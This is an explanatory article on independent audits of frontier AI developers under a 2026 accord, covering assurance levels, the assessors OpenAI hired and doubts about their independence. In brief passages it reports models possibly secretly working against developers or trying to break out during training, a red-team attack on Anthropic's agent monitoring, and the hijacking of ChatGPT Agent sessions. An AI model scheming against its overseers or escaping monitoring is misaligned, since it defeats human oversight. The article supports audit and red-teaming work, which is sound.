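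The laws leave open how much an audit proves. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, roughly the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor uses more non-public information and examines the whole company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now.

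Stating the level of assurance in each report would help anyone comparing two clean reports. It would also help if each finding listed the conditions under which it holds and expired when those conditions changed. For example, a finding about the biological classifier could expire when the company retrains it.

### What the six signatories have done

The accord does not require companies to announce their audits, so a short entry in this table does not mean that a company has done nothing.

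| Company | Public steps towards independent checks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reached agreements with four outside assessors in November; has a board committee that can oversee its safety decisions |
| Anthropic | Let METR test some of its monitoring in March; promised lasting access for embedded assessors in September |
| Google | Provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate" in its safety framework |
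| Meta | Had extended its rewards for reporting flaws to catastrophic risks by July |
| xAI | Musk has expressed general support for embedded assessments |
| Nvidia | Signed the accord |

Several of these steps came before the accord. Charnock and colleagues report that in March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that an outsider can find vulnerabilities a developer has missed, though the exercise covered only a small part of the company.

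Meta appears to have started with less in place than the others. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that Meta set up a way to audit its safety framework. The December deadlines should soon bring more information about all six companies, if they publish what they have done.

### Whether OpenAI's assessors cover biology or cyber

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work supports its commitments under the accord. The accord calls for an outside auditor to review controls in areas like biosecurity and cybersecurity, but none of the four assignments mentions misuse in either field. The descriptions below come from OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds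 Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Assignment | Length | Covers biological or cyber misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Not mentioned |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); a test of monitoring, still under discussion | Not stated | Not mentioned |
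| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Not mentioned |
| Goodfire | Analysis of the inner workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Not stated | Not mentioned |

OpenAI describes the focus as alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. This partly covers the accord's clause on unintended hacking. If a model tried to break out during the training run, METR might find the attempt, and Apollo will look for signs that models have undermined their developers during internal use. This focus was a reasonable starting point after the events of July.

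But none of the four is assigned to check whether a customer could get help with a pathogen, or whether a criminal could talk his way into Daybreak. Other outsiders, including SecureBio, Irregular and the British institute, test for misuse, but they mostly examine a model around its release and do not check whether the classifier still covers every product six months later. The two audit plans above would fill a gap in OpenAI's announced assessments.

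The newsletter also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That check is the core of an audit. To keep the accord's promise on biology and cyber, OpenAI would have to widen one of these assignments or hire someone else.

### Can the assessors be independent?

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the November terms fall well short of that. According to Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale, only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

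Apollo's assessors may talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably discourage an employee who wanted to report a hidden problem, especially since OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said they had improperly shared information.

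Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These are fair points about a pilot, and the company has good reasons to keep some messages private. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain the gap between the terms and Altman's promise, since OpenAI knows what access its own employees have.

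The right to publish matters as much as access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know where the gaps are. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

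These terms are better than some earlier ones. METR (2026) disclosed that when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. A security team can reasonably ask to remove a detail that would help an attacker, but it is much harder to see why a communications team should have a veto.

Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve their models. The newsletter cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but the board should not count it as an independent check.

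Closeness to staff can also weaken an auditor's judgment, even when nobody restricts her. Chiodo warns that assessors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But distance also makes an auditor's work harder. Chiodo says auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless as none.

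Other industries accept some closeness between inspectors and the companies they inspect, and try to limit its effects. Inspectors work on site at nuclear plants and banks, for example. An AI developer could rotate its assessors, and the board could hire them for a fixed term so that managers could not dismiss them over a bad report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company they audit. For example, developers could pay into a fund, and a separate body could choose the auditors and hire them with that money.

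Internal auditors can have access that outside assessors lack, including to Slack, but they are less independent because they work for the company. A board committee that receives both kinds of report can compare them. If the internal auditor finds unscreened traffic that the outside assessor never learned of, the committee should ask who decided what the assessor could see.

Many of the people who comment on these questions have a financial interest in the answers. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assessment firm argues that the accord needs minimum qualifications for assessors, conflict-of-interest rules and independent quality reviews. The article discloses that her firm sells accredited AI assurance. The accounting firm EY has published a guide for directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), and sells audit and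 risk services to such companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work.

Desai is right about the gap in the accord, but her firm's stake in the matter is a reason to be cautious about the remedy. If the rules required an accreditation that established assessment firms already hold, they could exclude small research groups that understand the models better. A large accounting firm may know how to sample exemption files but have nobody who can judge a virology protocol, while SecureBio may have the opposite problem. Standards should therefore require a team to have both skills, and let two organisations combine to meet that requirement.

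### The weakness of the US testing centre

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms. A government testing centre could also do some checks that private auditors can't, especially those involving classified information about weapons.

The American centre tested OpenAI's models for cyber, chemical and biological capability, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In 2025 its staff also found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. They combined these with a technique for hijacking the model and could take over a session in about half of their attempts.

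The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has become weaker since then. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In April a new director lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Repeating the laboratory trial of novices at its original cost of $1.9 million would take nearly a fifth of the centre's annual funding.

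Two unnamed former officials also said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. Critics fear that the administration could soften findings to suit the companies, while others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders can't tell which is happening while the centre publishes nothing.

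Because the centre is weak, nobody in the federal government is well placed to judge the auditors whom the six companies have promised to hire by the end of December. At its present size, the centre could probably do more good by inspecting a few of those audits each year than by trying to test every new model. To do this, it would need the right to see the auditors' evidence, which the accord does not give it.
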